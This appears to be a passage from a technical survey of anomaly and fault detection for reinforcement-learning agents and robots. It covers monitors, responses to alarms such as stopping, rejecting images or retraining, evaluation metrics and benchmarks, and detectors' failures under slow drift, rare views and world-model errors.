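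False alarms can cause unnecessary shutdowns, as Mittag and colleagues warn, and they also make operators less likely to heed real alarms. Raising the threshold makes false alarms less frequent, but the detector then misses more faults or detects them later.

### RAPT

*RAPT* (Munn, Tidd and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for humanoid robots with a target of false alarms in only 0.5% of episodes. It uses body signals rather than images and doesn't read the policy. The monitor runs 50 times a second, so a 1% false alarm rate per step would mean one false alarm every two seconds on average.

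RAPT uses a recurrent network that learns to reconstruct the robot's normal signals and estimates how much each one should vary. For walking at a commanded speed, a version that predicts the next signals from the last observation and action worked better. The score for each signal is its negative log-likelihood, which is high when the signal is improbable. RAPT raises an alarm if any signal's score exceeds its nominal maximum by five standard deviations, or if the average score across all signals exceeds its own nominal maximum by three. An optional check also flags any signal outside its normal range.

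In simulation, with false alarms in 0.5% of normal episodes, RAPT caught 72% of faults on average over four tasks, compared with 38% for the best competing method. A good AUROC doesn't ensure good alarms. PatchAD had a higher AUROC than an isolation forest (0.73 vs. 0.69), but at the same false-alarm rate it caught only 16% of faults, while the isolation forest caught 34%. Scoring the signals separately was RAPT's most important design choice, probably because many faults affect only a few joints or sensors.

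On a real Unitree G1 humanoid, RAPT with the range check caught 56 of 63 faults, which included collisions, added weight and motor failures. It raised one false alarm in 15 normal runs, during a ten-minute run. Fifteen runs are too few to test a 0.5% false-alarm target, since one false alarm in 15 is compatible with a true rate from about 0.2% to 32%. Munn and colleagues set the thresholds with three one-minute runs, while a conformal threshold for the same target would have needed 199 runs. They describe their rule as a practical compromise.

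### Stopping

The simplest response to an alarm is to stop the agent. *CURA* (2026) measured the effect of stopping on AI agents that operate computer software, not on visual reinforcement learning agents. At a threshold that flagged 10% of successful runs, stopping at the alarm saved 27% of the steps but reduced the success rate from 80.3% to 72.3%. False alarms account for the whole loss, because they stopped a tenth of the runs that would have succeeded. Handing flagged runs over instead of ending them avoided the loss. The same threshold gave three times as many false alarms when conditions changed.

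Stopping may benefit a robot more, because it can prevent damage as well as wasted effort. But a drone can't just switch off in mid-air, so it needs a safe action, such as hovering or climbing, that still works despite the fault.

### Rejecting the image

If the camera is at fault, the agent can ignore the image and continue from its world model's prediction. In *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, Zollicoffer and colleagues tested this on DreamerV3 agents driving from images in CARLA. The method uses the agent's own world model and works as follows:

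1. Reconstruct the new image without using the history, and measure the average pixel error.
2. Accept the image if the error is below a threshold, set five standard deviations above the mean error in normal driving.
3. Otherwise, clean the image by reconstructing it with the history, and test the cleaned version.
4. If that fails too, discard the image and let the policy act on the predicted latent state.

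In a four-lane driving task, this gave higher scores than the unmodified agent, a median filter and a world model designed to resist noise, under every type of image corruption tested. Corrupting a larger share of the images generally did more harm than corrupting them more strongly, perhaps because the model then had to predict for longer without a usable image.

Zollicoffer and colleagues also tested a classifier trained to recognize images with random (Gaussian) noise. It worked better than a rule based on the KL surprise when images had that noise, but much worse when they had glare. With noise in 75% of images, the average driving score was 572 with the classifier and 242 with the surprise rule. Under glare, the scores were −578 and 100, respectively.

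Rejecting images can also help an agent carry out a safe response. In one CARLA scenario with an unfamiliar event, the agent failed every time if it did not respond. When it had to carry out a prescribed response, such as pulling over, it still failed 63% of the time, because the strange images corrupted the latent state that the policy acts on. When it also rejected images, it failed 8% of the time.

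Rejecting the image and relying on the model's prediction suits a sensory anomaly. In a crosswind, however, the image is right and the prediction is wrong, so a drone that rejected images of the drifting pad would steer as if the air were still. A false alarm causes a similar problem, because the agent ignores a good image and may miss a real obstacle.

### Retraining after an alarm

When the environment has changed permanently, the agent can learn the new conditions. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* starts retraining when the average prediction error for either the observations or the reward moves more than three standard deviations from its recent mean. The detector uses the agent's own DreamerV3 world model and needs a reward signal during deployment. The robots in the experiments used state variables instead of images.

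After an alarm, the robot keeps operating while new experience updates both the world model and the policy. Retraining ends when the reward, the prediction errors and the training losses have settled.

| Robot | Change | Time until behaviour largely recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated walker | One joint's gear ratio halved | Under 10,000 steps (2 minutes of simulated time) |
| Simulated four-legged robot | One leg limited to a third of its speed | About 5,000 steps (4 minutes) |
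| Model car | Moved from simulation to a real track | About 10,000 steps (8 minutes) |

The walker's final reward was slightly lower than before, and in one other run the four-legged robot never recovered. The car took about 40,000 steps to regain the reward it had earned in simulation. When the team put socks on its rear wheels, it learned to drive a little more slowly and stopped slipping.

The robots have to make mistakes in order to learn. The car crashed before its driving improved, and the researchers acknowledge that such unpredictable behaviour usually makes the method unusable in practice. A drone that needed several minutes of trial and error to adapt to a crosswind would probably crash before it did. Retraining also discards all experience from before the alarm, so a false alarm could trigger changes to a policy that was working well.

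## Measuring detection performance

Aborting a landing or retraining a policy after an alarm makes sense only if most alarms are real and come early enough. Papers use several metrics to measure this, and the same detector can look excellent on one and useless on another.

### Five measures of one windy landing

Suppose a crosswind starts when a drone has 100 steps left in its landing. The detector gives each of the first 90 steps a score of 3 and each of the last 10 a score of 7, as the drone drifts further off course. In the last 100 steps of a normal landing, 98 steps score 1 and the other two score 6 because of glare.

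AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous step scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, with ties counting as half. If 90% of anomalous steps score 3, which is higher than 98 of the 100 normal steps, and the other 10% score 7, which is higher than all 100, the AUROC is 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.982.

The false-positive rate at 95% detection is the share of normal steps flagged when the threshold is just low enough to flag 95% of the anomalous steps. Here the threshold must be low enough to flag a score of 3, so it also flags the two normal steps with glare, for a rate of 2%. A detector that scored steps at random would have a rate of about 95%.

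AUPRC is the area under the precision–recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged steps that are anomalous, and recall is the share of anomalous steps that the detector flags. AUPRC averages precision over all levels of recall. In this example it is also about 0.98. Unlike AUROC, AUPRC depends on how common anomalies are. With 10,000 normal steps, 200 of them affected by glare, the AUROC would still be 0.982 but the AUPRC would fall to 0.40. A random detector's AUPRC is roughly the share of steps that are anomalous.

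Detection delay depends on the threshold. If the designers set it at 6, the highest normal score, the alarm sounds 90 steps after the wind starts. A drone with only 60 steps to abort would already have missed the pad, even though the detector's AUROC is 0.982. A threshold of 2 would detect the wind at once, but glare would also trigger the alarm.

The episode-level false alarm rate is the share of normal flights with at least one alarm. At a threshold of 2, only 2% of normal steps set off the alarm. But if every flight includes two steps of glare that set it off, the episode-level rate is 100%.

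### Counting the delay

A fault can exist for some time before it affects anything the detector can observe. *NovGrid* (Balloch, Lin and colleagues, 2022) describes a grid world in which a yellow key opens a door until, without warning, only a blue key does. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) notes that the agent can't see such a change and has to encounter it. If the keys switch at step 10, the agent tries the door at step 60, and the detector raises an alarm at step 62, the delay is 52 steps from the change but 2 from the first visible sign.

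*OOD-RL-Bench* measures detection delay from the onset of the fault, while Zollicoffer and colleagues measure it from the first step at which the fault is observable. Measuring from the onset shows how long the agent ran with an undetected fault. Measuring from the first observable step is fairer to the detector, but someone who knows the environment has to decide when the fault became visible. That is easy for the key. If friction rises a little at every step, however, there is no obvious first sign, and choosing a late step can make almost any delay look short.

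Testers also need a rule for counting missed faults in the average delay. *OOD-RL-Bench* gives each miss a delay of 334 steps, the time from the onset to the end of the episode. If a detector catches 10 of 20 faults after 4 steps each and misses the rest, its average delay is 169 steps under this rule, but 4 steps if testers leave out the misses. The 169-step average would also rise in a task with longer episodes, even with the same detector. Reporting the share of faults caught and the median delay for those faults avoids both problems.

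A short detection delay means little unless the false alarm rate is also known. *OOD-RL-Bench* measures the delay to the first high score after the anomaly's onset, so a detector that always signaled an alarm would have a delay of zero.

### Altering recordings or applying faults live

Researchers can record a normal run and alter the observations afterwards, or apply the fault while the policy is running. Altering recordings takes little effort and gives every detector the same faulty run, with the untouched original for comparison. But the policy never received the altered observations, so the recording doesn't show how it would have reacted to them.

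Testers need the live method for faults in the motors, load, friction or wind. If a tester edits a log to mark a motor as stuck, the positions in the log still come from a working motor. Any detector that compares commands with movements would then be tested on a contradiction created by the edit.

A recording edited to simulate a sensor fault, such as a fogged lens, is accurate only until the fault would have changed the policy's action. A drone that steers by its camera may reach that point within a step or two, so it is better to test visual agents live for sensor faults too.

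An early study, *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro, 2021), changed the physics in environments without images and corrupted the observations in visual ones. Ensembles gave the best results of the three uncertainty methods tested. Because the study didn't change the physics in visual environments, its results don't show whether a detector could identify such changes from camera images.

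### NovGrid, HackAtari and the RealWorldRL suite

Zollicoffer and colleagues took their live faults from three collections of altered environments. These collections are mainly for testing how well agents cope with change, so the detection measures had to come from elsewhere.

NovGrid adds 11 ready-made changes to MiniGrid, including a door that needs two keys, a pick-up command that works only when the agent repeats it, and moves that cover two squares instead of one. The software switches to the changed world at the start of an episode the tester chooses. Balloch and colleagues call a change a barrier if it lengthens the best solution, a shortcut if it shortens that solution, and a delta if the length stays the same.

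Some shortcuts are impossible to detect because they don't change the agent's images or actions. For example, if lava becomes harmless, an agent that has learned to avoid it never touches it and behaves as before. NovGrid's own metrics measure agents' recovery after a change. In a trial with the switched keys, an agent that had trained for 500,000 steps needed about 300,000 more for its performance to stabilize again.

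*HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) creates 50 variations on 16 Atari games by changing values in each game's memory as it runs. In Freeway, where the player crosses a busy road, some memory cells hold the cars' colours and others control their movement. The software can therefore turn every car black, or make the cars drive side by side without changing how they look.

The team trained agents on images from the original games, then tested them on the variations without any detector. People practised on the original games before playing both versions. The table gives average scores.

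| Change | Agent, original | Agent, changed | People, original | People, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: all cars one colour | 31.4 | 24.6 | 21.7 | 29.3 |
| Freeway: cars side by side | 31.4 | 20.4 | 21.7 | 22.4 |
| Boxing: one arm disabled | 90.9 | 1.9 | 0.6 | −12.8 |
| Pong: opponent stands still after hitting the ball | 16.0 | −12.6 | −13.7 | −12.2 |
| Kangaroo: no enemies or falling coconuts | 1,838 | 0 | 2,344 | 12,200 |

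Repainting the cars cost the agent about a fifth of its score, although people did better. Removing the dangers from Kangaroo made it much easier for people, but the agent scored nothing. A tester therefore can't tell by eye whether a change is harmless to a policy. The Pong variation is a good test of sequence-based detectors because the opponent's paddle looks ordinary in any single frame. Delfosse and colleagues confirmed that agents had learned to follow this paddle instead of the ball.

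The RealWorldRL suite adds common difficulties of real machines to the simulated robots of the DeepMind Control Suite. *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2020) lists nine of these difficulties, including delays in sensors and motors, partial views of the world and tight limits on computing time. Two leading learning algorithms failed quickly even when the team combined only mild versions of the difficulties. The simulated robots usually supply state vectors, so anyone testing a visual detector has to render camera images instead. *Gym4ReaL* (2025), which presents a later suite, points out that RealWorldRL simulates some difficulties of real tasks but not the tasks themselves.

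### OOD-RL-Bench

*OOD-RL-Bench*, released in July 2026, is a framework for comparing detectors on the same faults. Its published results come from one environment, LunarLander, and one trained policy. Each state is eight numbers describing the craft's position, speed, tilt and rotation, and whether each leg is touching the ground. The detectors receive the states and recorded actions, but no images or policy internals.

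The team fitted eight detectors to 30 normal episodes of 500 steps. It then tested them on 20 episodes for each of nine anomalies, with the anomaly always beginning at step 166.

Starting every anomaly at the same step makes it easy to overrate a detector. A detector that only counted steps would score every anomalous step higher than every normal step before it, for an AUROC of 1. Haider and colleagues started each anomaly at a random step, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If the starting points are spread evenly across the episode and the steps from all episodes are pooled, the step counter still has an AUROC of about 0.83, because late steps are anomalous more often than early ones.

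*OOD-RL-Bench* uses matched-time negatives, as the tests of ACTI did. It compares scores after the anomaly's onset with scores from the same time steps of a normal episode with the same random seed, so a detector that only counted time steps would have an AUROC of 0.5.

The team also ran null tests, labelling the steps after step 166 as anomalous in episodes without anomalies. A detector whose scores do not drift should have an AUROC of about 0.5. Five of the eight detectors had AUROCs between 0.64 and 0.68, and the Lyapunov detector had 0.812.

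The Lyapunov detector measures how quickly the craft's path separates from the most similar path in the nominal data. Its scores were higher late in normal episodes, perhaps because the craft moves differently once it has landed. Its average AUROC over the nine anomalies was 0.901 when steps after the onset were compared with steps before it, but only 0.539 with matched-time negatives, so most of its apparent performance came from distinguishing late steps from early ones. PEDM, which predicts the next state from the current state and action, had the best matched-time average at 0.874, down from 0.935 in the before-and-after comparison.

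| Detector | AUROC | AUPRC | False-positive rate at 95% detection | Delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEDM | 0.874 | 0.851 | 0.378 | 272 |
| Window statistics | 0.839 | 0.847 | 0.384 | 49 |
| Kernel density estimate | 0.730 | 0.743 | 0.609 | 163 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.720 | 0.740 | 0.642 | 132 |
| Autoencoder | 0.705 | 0.717 | 0.668 | 130 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.649 | 0.675 | 0.743 | 109 |
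| Lyapunov divergence | 0.539 | 0.530 | 0.742 | 262 |
| CUSUM | 0.495 | 0.556 | 0.806 | 146 |

PEDM had the best AUROC and the longest delay. Its threshold was the highest score on held-out normal data, and many anomalous scores were above the matching normal ones but below this maximum. The window statistics had almost the same AUROC and raised the alarm more than 200 steps sooner on average. A different threshold might narrow the gap, so the delays depend on both the detector and its alarm rule.

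For each anomaly, the next table gives the results of the detector with the highest AUROC. The team added the first five anomalies to recordings and applied the last four live.

| Anomaly | Best detector | AUROC | False-positive rate at 95% detection | Delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Window statistics | 0.999 | 0.000 | 0.1 |
| Readings dropping to zero | Window statistics | 0.998 | 0.000 | 0.9 |
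| Readings shuffled in time | Window statistics | 0.999 | 0.000 | 0.0 |
| Sudden shift in all readings | Kernel density estimate | 0.997 | 0.006 | 0.0 |
| Delayed observations | PEDM | 0.697 | 0.846 | 323 |
| Stuck control | Kernel density estimate | 0.919 | 0.509 | 45 |
| Exaggerated movements | PEDM | 0.927 | 0.170 | 297 |
| Gradually exaggerated movements | PEDM | 0.869 | 0.487 | 326 |
| Exaggerated movements only when the main engine fires | PEDM | 0.636 | 0.876 | 334 |

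Noise and missing readings were very easy to detect. Delayed observations and the last fault, which the benchmark calls action-conditioned dynamics, were much harder. PEDM's delay of 334 steps on the last fault means that it raised no alarm in any of the 20 episodes. CUSUM had the shortest delay on that fault, at 146 steps, but its AUROC of 0.470 suggests that its alarms were mostly unrelated to the fault.

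AUROC alone isn't enough to measure detection performance. For the stuck control, the AUROC was 0.919, but a threshold that caught 95% of the anomalous steps would also flag half of the normal ones. The kernel density estimate did well on this fault because the craft drifted to unusual positions, so the result is little evidence of whether it can diagnose motor faults.

Difficulty also depends on how strong the testers make each fault. PEDM's AUROC for exaggerated movements was 0.608 at the mildest setting and 0.927 at the strongest, the setting used in the table. The table's figures are slightly too high because they come from the best of eight detectors, chosen using the same test episodes on which the detectors were scored.

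These results don't show how detectors would rank on images, because they come from one environment and one policy, with eight numbers per observation. The team says image-based environments would need further implementation and testing. But the matched-time comparison and the null test would work just as well with images.

### What Müller and colleagues ask of a test

Müller and colleagues argued in 2022 that much of the field was solving ordinary pattern-recognition problems, with reinforcement learning merely supplying the data. Their examples included random noise, images turned upside down and frames from a different game. A pretrained vision network could probably detect many of these without considering the agent's actions at all. They set out six demands for better tests:

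1. Nominal data are plentiful, but no representative set of anomalies exists.
2. Anomalies have a meaning within the environment, such as road workers or an unfamiliar traffic sign, and conditions can change over time.
3. The detector receives no reward signal after deployment.
4. Researchers state whether they train the detector with the agent or afterwards, and whether it can read the agent's internals.
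5. False alarms, missed anomalies and delays are all low.
6. The system has a suitable response to an alarm.

The second demand makes results harder to compare across tasks, as Müller and colleagues acknowledge, because meaningful anomalies are specific to a task. The fourth is a choice that researchers have to make and report. An agent-agnostic detector takes what Müller and colleagues call the black-box option.

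The table checks recent work against the demands that most clearly separate the studies.

| Study | Observations | Anomalies with a meaning in the task | Works without reward | Works without reading the agent | Response to alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zollicoffer and colleagues | Images | Mostly | Yes | No | None |
| Santhanam and colleagues | Images | Yes | Yes | Yes | Pause, nudge or restart |
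| Beddow and colleagues | Joint positions estimated from images | Yes | Yes | Yes | Warning lamp for the operator |
| *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* | State variables | Yes | No | No | Retraining |
| *OOD-RL-Bench* | State vectors | Partly | Yes | Yes | None |

The door-handle detector by Santhanam and colleagues comes closest to meeting the demands, but it raises false alarms too often to meet the fifth. The crane monitor by Beddow and colleagues was tested more strictly, on whole runs instead of single frames, but it had no learned policy to monitor.

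The correlated noise in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* partly meets the second demand, but it is only a rough substitute for a smudge on an image.

### A minimum fair test for a visual detector

A fair test of an agent-agnostic visual detector needs several policies that perform the same task in different ways, so that the results don't depend on one agent's behavior. In the fake-goal test by Zollicoffer and colleagues, the KL bound's accuracy was 0.49 for an agent that had always started on the same side of the map and 0.91 after training from both sides. Evaluators should test the detector on each new policy twice, first unchanged and then refitted.

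The anomaly types in the final test must be new to the designers. For example, they might develop the detector using noise and a blocked lens, fix all its settings, and only then test it on altered friction and delayed video. Zollicoffer and colleagues warn about experimenter bias here and report that they developed their methods before choosing Atari and the control tasks as test environments. They were less strict with the two competing detectors, whose settings they tuned for each environment.

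The test also needs harmless visual changes, such as a new background or a different time of day. The Freeway results show why testers should first run each policy under the change and confirm that its reward stays the same. Testers should report alarms about harmless changes separately, so that an operator can judge how many interruptions a change of season would cause.

Thresholds should come from nominal data alone. The false-positive rate at 95% detection needs labelled anomalies to find its threshold, so it is useful for comparing scores in a laboratory but not for setting a drone's alarm. Even among nominal thresholds, the best choice can depend on the task. Haider and colleagues tried three for PEDM on state vectors: the average score on held-out normal data, the highest score, and 1.5 times the highest. The highest score gave the best F1 on the pole-balancing task (0.92, against 0.62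 for the average), but the average gave the best F1 on a simulated running cheetah (0.83, against 0.60 for the highest). Designers without examples of anomalies could not have known which rule to prefer, so a fair test has to fix the rule in advance.

Finally, testers should check whether alarms come before the agent loses reward. They can log the reward without showing it to the detector, and find the first step at which the total falls below the normal range for that point in the episode. The warning time is then

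warning time = step of reward loss − step of alarm,

which is negative if the alarm comes too late. In a task such as landing, where most of the reward may come at the end, testers could use the last moment at which the drone can still abort safely. In the windy landing, that moment came 60 steps after the onset and the alarm after 90, so the warning time was −30 steps.

Haider and colleagues came close to measuring warning time, using a simulated arm and state vectors. They applied an outside force at increasing strengths, and PEDM detected it well at strengths that reduced the arm's reward only slightly. But they compared averages at each strength, which don't show whether the alarm came before the drop in reward in any one episode. A test of warning time also has to apply every fault, including sensor faults, while the agent is running, because altering a recording afterwards doesn't change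 the reward.

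## Anomalies that these detectors miss or mistake

Most of the faults that researchers use to test detectors begin suddenly and at full strength, but a real lens usually fogs over gradually. Detectors based on prediction error have trouble with gradual faults. *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (2026) points out that the error may rise only after conditions have changed, especially when they change slowly.

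### Slow drift

*The Boiling Frog Threshold* (Hong, 2026) measures how fast a sensor must drift for a detector to flag it. The tests used four simulated walking robots from the MuJoCo physics engine, with state vectors of 11 to 105 numbers and no images. Hong trained a separate network on the finished policy's runs to predict the next state from the current state and action. The network's squared error was the raw anomaly score, so the detectors used none of the policy's internals.

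Hong added an offset to the velocity readings from step 300 of each 1,000-step episode and increased it by a fixed amount, ε, at every step. Hong tested 16 values of ε, from 0.0001 to 0.5, with 80 episodes for each condition. The main detector raised an alarm when a running average of the error stayed well above its earlier level for several steps. Two other detectors used the error's variance and its percentiles.

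Hong reports that for every robot and detector, the detection rate jumped from about 0% to about 100% within a narrow range of ε. The main detector's threshold depends on its settings. The table gives this threshold and the offset that a drift at the threshold would reach by the end of an episode.

| Robot | Normal prediction error | Threshold for ε | Offset after 700 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.163 | 0.0003–0.004 | 0.21–2.8 |
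| Walker2d | 0.095 | 0.0003–0.003 | 0.21–2.1 |
| Ant | 0.025 | 0.0001–0.001 | 0.07–0.7 |
| Hopper | 0.002 | 0.007–0.012 | Robot usually fell first |

A more accurate model did not make slow drift easier to detect. Hopper had the lowest prediction error but the highest threshold for detecting drift. Enlarging the network also left the thresholds almost unchanged, because the main detector measures errors relative to their normal spread.

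The thresholds probably depend on episode length too. A drift half as fast as the threshold would take 1,400 steps to reach the same offset, so a detector that misses it in Hong's test might catch it in a longer episode.

CUSUM adds up small excesses, which should help it detect slow drift, but Hong found that it raised false alarms more than 95% of the time when there was no drift, because the prediction error fluctuates even in normal operation. CUSUM wasn't the best detector of gradual change in *OOD-RL-Bench* either. Window statistics raised the alarm there after 81 steps on average, about 245 steps before PEDM, although PEDM had the higher AUROC.

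### Periodic drift

Hong also tested an offset that followed a sine wave with a period of 100 steps. No detector caught it on any robot, even at the highest intensity, 0.5. Hong attributes this to the positive and negative deviations canceling over each cycle, which leaves no trace of the drift in the prediction error for a detector to find.

This explanation doesn't work for squared errors. An offset of −0.5 adds as much to a squared error as an offset of +0.5, and over a full cycle the square of a sine wave averages one half, not zero.

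The supporting comparison also used drifts of very different sizes. On HalfCheetah at an intensity of 0.01, the error signal's power was 201.6 times its normal level under linear drift and 0.8 times under periodic drift. But at that intensity the linear drift reaches 7 after 700 steps, while the periodic drift, a sine wave, never exceeds 0.01. The sine wave's mean square is 0.00005, which would be too small to notice beside a normal error of 0.163 even if nothing cancelled.

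Size alone may not explain why sine waves of 0.5 were missed. At its strictest settings, the main detector needed linear offsets above 0.5 on HalfCheetah and Ant, so the sine waves may have been too small. But at the most sensitive settings, much smaller linear offsets triggered alarms, although some of those alarms may have been false.

In Walker2d, detectors flagged 12% to 44% of episodes that had almost no drift, yet Hong reports detection rates near zero for periodic drift. These results are consistent only if the near-zero rates exclude the usual false alarms, a correction that Hong applies elsewhere in the paper.

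A rival explanation, as with the smudged lens, is that a slow offset shifts the model's input and its target almost equally. Suppose the robot speeds up from 3.0 to 3.1 while its sensor reads 0.5 too high. The readings are 3.5 and 3.6, and a model that expects a rise of 0.1 predicts them perfectly. If o is the offset and Δ is the change in state that the model predicts, the fault adds this to the error:

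[Δ(sₜ + oₜ, aₜ) − Δ(sₜ, aₜ)] − (oₜ₊₁ − oₜ)

The last term is the change in the offset from one step to the next. For the strongest sine wave, this change is at most 0.031, so its square is at most about 0.001, which is less than even Hopper's normal error. The bracketed term is the error the model makes because it starts from a wrong reading. This error should stay small while the readings resemble the training data, but linear drift eventually carries them far outside that range.

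The *Fault Detection and Isolation Tools (FDITOOLS) User's Guide* (2017) describes the same effect in fault-diagnosis theory. Some faults show up in the error only briefly, even though the faults themselves persist.

An experiment could decide between the explanations by comparing anomalies of the same maximum size: a constant offset of 0.5, a linear drift that stops at 0.5, and two sine waves of amplitude 0.5, one repeating every 100 steps and the other every 10. If cancellation is the cause, detectors should catch the offset and the drift but miss both waves. If the rival explanation is right, they should miss the drift, the slow wave, and the offset after its first step, but do better on the fast wave, which changes by up to 0.31 per step.

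Hong did not test images, but the same effect could make a detector miss fog that thickens slowly. One remedy is to check the camera against a sensor that doesn't share its fault. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) uses a robot's joint readings and the camera's calibration to work out where the robot should appear in the image. If the camera has moved, the robot appears somewhere else. The tests used simulated images with rotated viewpoints, but not a viewpoint that drifted during a run.

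Another remedy is to compare observations further apart in time, so that a slow change has longer to show. *VLA-Corrector* can compare image latents several steps apart, but its purpose is to catch failing action sequences, not sensor drift. The crane monitor by Beddow and colleagues uses a fixed estimate of normal dynamics, which might also help, but they tested it on motors weakened by a constant amount, not on gradual wear.

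Adversarial inputs are harder to detect than natural faults because an adversary can search for inputs that a detector misses. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats the two separately. *ARB4WM* found that simple image-processing defences gave camera-based agents only limited protection against attacks designed to account for them.

### Failure before the alarm

Hopper, a one-legged robot, often fell before any detector reacted. With a drift of 0.05 per step, it fell on average 25 steps after the drift began, at an offset of about 1.25, and no detector raised an alarm. Hong estimates that the detectors needed about 50 steps of data after the drift began. The problem was milder on Walker2d and did not occur on the two steadier robots.

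A drift of 0.05 is well above Hopper's detection threshold, so this result contradicts the claim that detection rises steadily to 100%. Slower drift probably left the robot standing long enough for the detector to respond. Hopper also fell in about half of the episodes with almost no drift, so the drift did not cause every fall.

One remedy is to estimate how badly the camera has deteriorated instead of waiting for the agent to fail. Aher (2026), in *Safety-Critical Camera Reliability Monitoring for ADAS via Degradation-Aware Uncertainty Pattern Analysis*, trained a network to do this for driver-assistance cameras. From a single image, it estimates the severity s, from 0 to 1, of 12 known problems, including fog, glare and a blocked lens. It combines them into a health score:

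H = Π (1 − sᵢ)^cᵢ

The symbol Π multiplies the factors for all 12 problems, and c is larger for more dangerous problems. At a severity of 0.3, a blocked lens gives a score of 0.52, while image compression gives 0.76.

Aher tested the monitor on driving images with artificial damage of increasing severity. For the seven types of damage that made an object detector fail, the health score fell below 0.8 before the detector failed, with an average lead of 0.47 on the severity scale. Because the lead is measured in severity rather than time, the warning could be long if fog thickens slowly and very short if mud hits the lens. The method also needs training examples of each type of damage, and the test didn't involve a reinforcement learning agent.

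Another remedy is to judge the risk of an action. Liu and colleagues combine their image-based failure detector with a predictor that takes the robot's actions into account. Of their five example runs of the robot policy OpenVLA in simulation, three failed. The predictor raised an alarm before the image-based detector in two of the failures, and it alone raised one in the third, where the gripper rotated too far. Neither raised an alarm in the two successful runs. These examples suggest that monitoring actions can give earlier warning, but the policy's own mistakes caused the failures, not faulty sensors.

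A monitor can also appear to give early warning when it is only measuring elapsed time, because failed runs often last longer than successful ones. *EgoOddball* (2026), an audit of early-warning claims, cites a study in which counting the policy's action sequences gave an AUROC of 1.000. When the same study compared only the early part of each run, the AUROC of a task-progress monitor fell from 0.979 to 0.637.

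### Rare but normal views

A detector can also raise an alarm when nothing is wrong. Zollicoffer and colleagues showed this in MiniGrid with an agent that had to pass through a door from the left side of a small map to a goal on the right. The agent has little reason to turn around during training, so its world model's training data rarely includes the back of the door. If the agent later starts on the right, the detector can flag that view as new, although it was always part of the environment.

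In the FakeGoal test, the goal was disabled, so reaching it no longer ended the task. Only contact with the fake goal counted as truly novel, but the detectors also flagged other transitions, most often at the open door. The KL bound had an accuracy of 0.49, PP-Mare 0.46 and RIQN 0.21. With an agent trained from both sides of the map before the goal was disabled, the KL bound's accuracy rose to 0.91.

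This test used images and is good evidence that a narrow record causes false alarms. But broader training changed both the policy and the world model, and accuracy doesn't separate the remaining false alarms from the misses. Zollicoffer and colleagues also note that flagging the door was technically correct, because the world model had not learned what was behind it.

A detector that is not updated when the policy changes is likely to raise the same kind of false alarm, because the new policy may seek out views that the old one avoided. The detector may also miss situations that it still treats as normal but that the retrained policy has forgotten how to handle. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* assumes that the world model and the policy are unfamiliar with the same situations, which would then no longer be true.

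False alarms are especially harmful when they trigger retraining, because each one can push the policy further from the behaviour the detector was trained on. *Neural Fidelity Calibration for Informative Sim-to-Real Adaptation* (2025) monitored simulated robots as their policies adapted. Its detector flagged 96% to 100% of anomalous episodes collected from saved versions of the policies. Its false alarm rate was 1% of short time windows on flat ground and up to 7% on rough ground. However, the paper measured false alarms in a separate test, so it doesn't show whether they became more common as the policies changed.

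Designers can broaden the record by adding flights that begin at different starting points or use earlier versions of the policy. The FakeGoal result supports this for images, but only with the agent's own world model.

A harmless change to the camera can cause the same problem as a change of policy. *Renormaly* (2026) found that detectors that compare image features with a stored reference often mistake such a change for a defect. In its tests, the features still contained most of the information needed to find real defects, but the reference no longer matched the new images. Aligning the images with the reference improved detection without retraining the detector. Adding 16 normal images to the old reference did not explain the improvement.

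These anomaly detection tests used separate images and no agent. On a drone, the same alignment could hide problems such as fog, which might change every image in a similar way and so look like a new camera setting.

### Errors in the world model

A gap between the predicted and the actual image may mean that the world has changed or that the world model made a mistake. *MEND* looks for the second kind of error by checking whether a predicted latent could follow from the current one. It works as follows:

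1. Take the latents of two consecutive real images.
2. Add random noise to the second.
3. Train a network to point from the noisy latent back towards the clean one, given the first.
4. Apply the network to the world model's prediction and measure how large a correction it suggests.

The network learns only from real transitions, without labelled errors, actions or policy internals. Each latent has 196 parts, one per image patch, so the size of the correction to each part also shows where the prediction looks wrong.

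The tests used images from two simple navigation tasks, Wall and PointMaze, and a frozen world model built on DINOv2 features. MEND detected bad predictions with an AUROC of 0.80 on Wall and 0.69 on PointMaze, compared with 0.65 and 0.63 for a single Gaussian. The team counted the half of the predictions with the larger errors as bad, whether or not they showed anything impossible.

MEND was better at locating errors than correcting them. On PointMaze, it located the wrong patches with an average precision of 0.87, where chance is 0.50. Its suggested correction improved almost every prediction, but reduced the error by only 6.4% on Wall and 3.0% on PointMaze.

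MEND misses a prediction that is wrong but still possible. If the model predicts that the agent will move left but the agent moves right, the predicted position is still a valid one. Checking whether the prediction fits the action did not help (AUROC 0.490 on Wall). The world model had used the same action to make its prediction, so even wrong predictions usually fitted the action.

An anomaly detector could apply MEND's network to both the arriving latent and the predicted one, but the paper did not test this combination.

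| Predicted latent | Arriving latent | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Implausible | Plausible | Error in the world model |
| Plausible | Implausible | Anomaly, such as a suddenly blocked lens |
| Plausible | Plausible, but different | Either one |

A crosswind would often belong in the last row. It moves the drone to a position it could have reached with a different command, so the new image looks plausible even though the prediction was wrong. The same is true when an obstacle disappears from a model's predictions after several steps, since an empty road also looks plausible.

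### Velocity in a still image

Some world models can lose information about speed before they make any prediction. In *Frozen in a Frame*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), which predict the latent of the next image instead of its pixels. LeWorldModel, a JEPA, is trained to predict the latent of a single frame, and a frame without motion blur shows only where things are.

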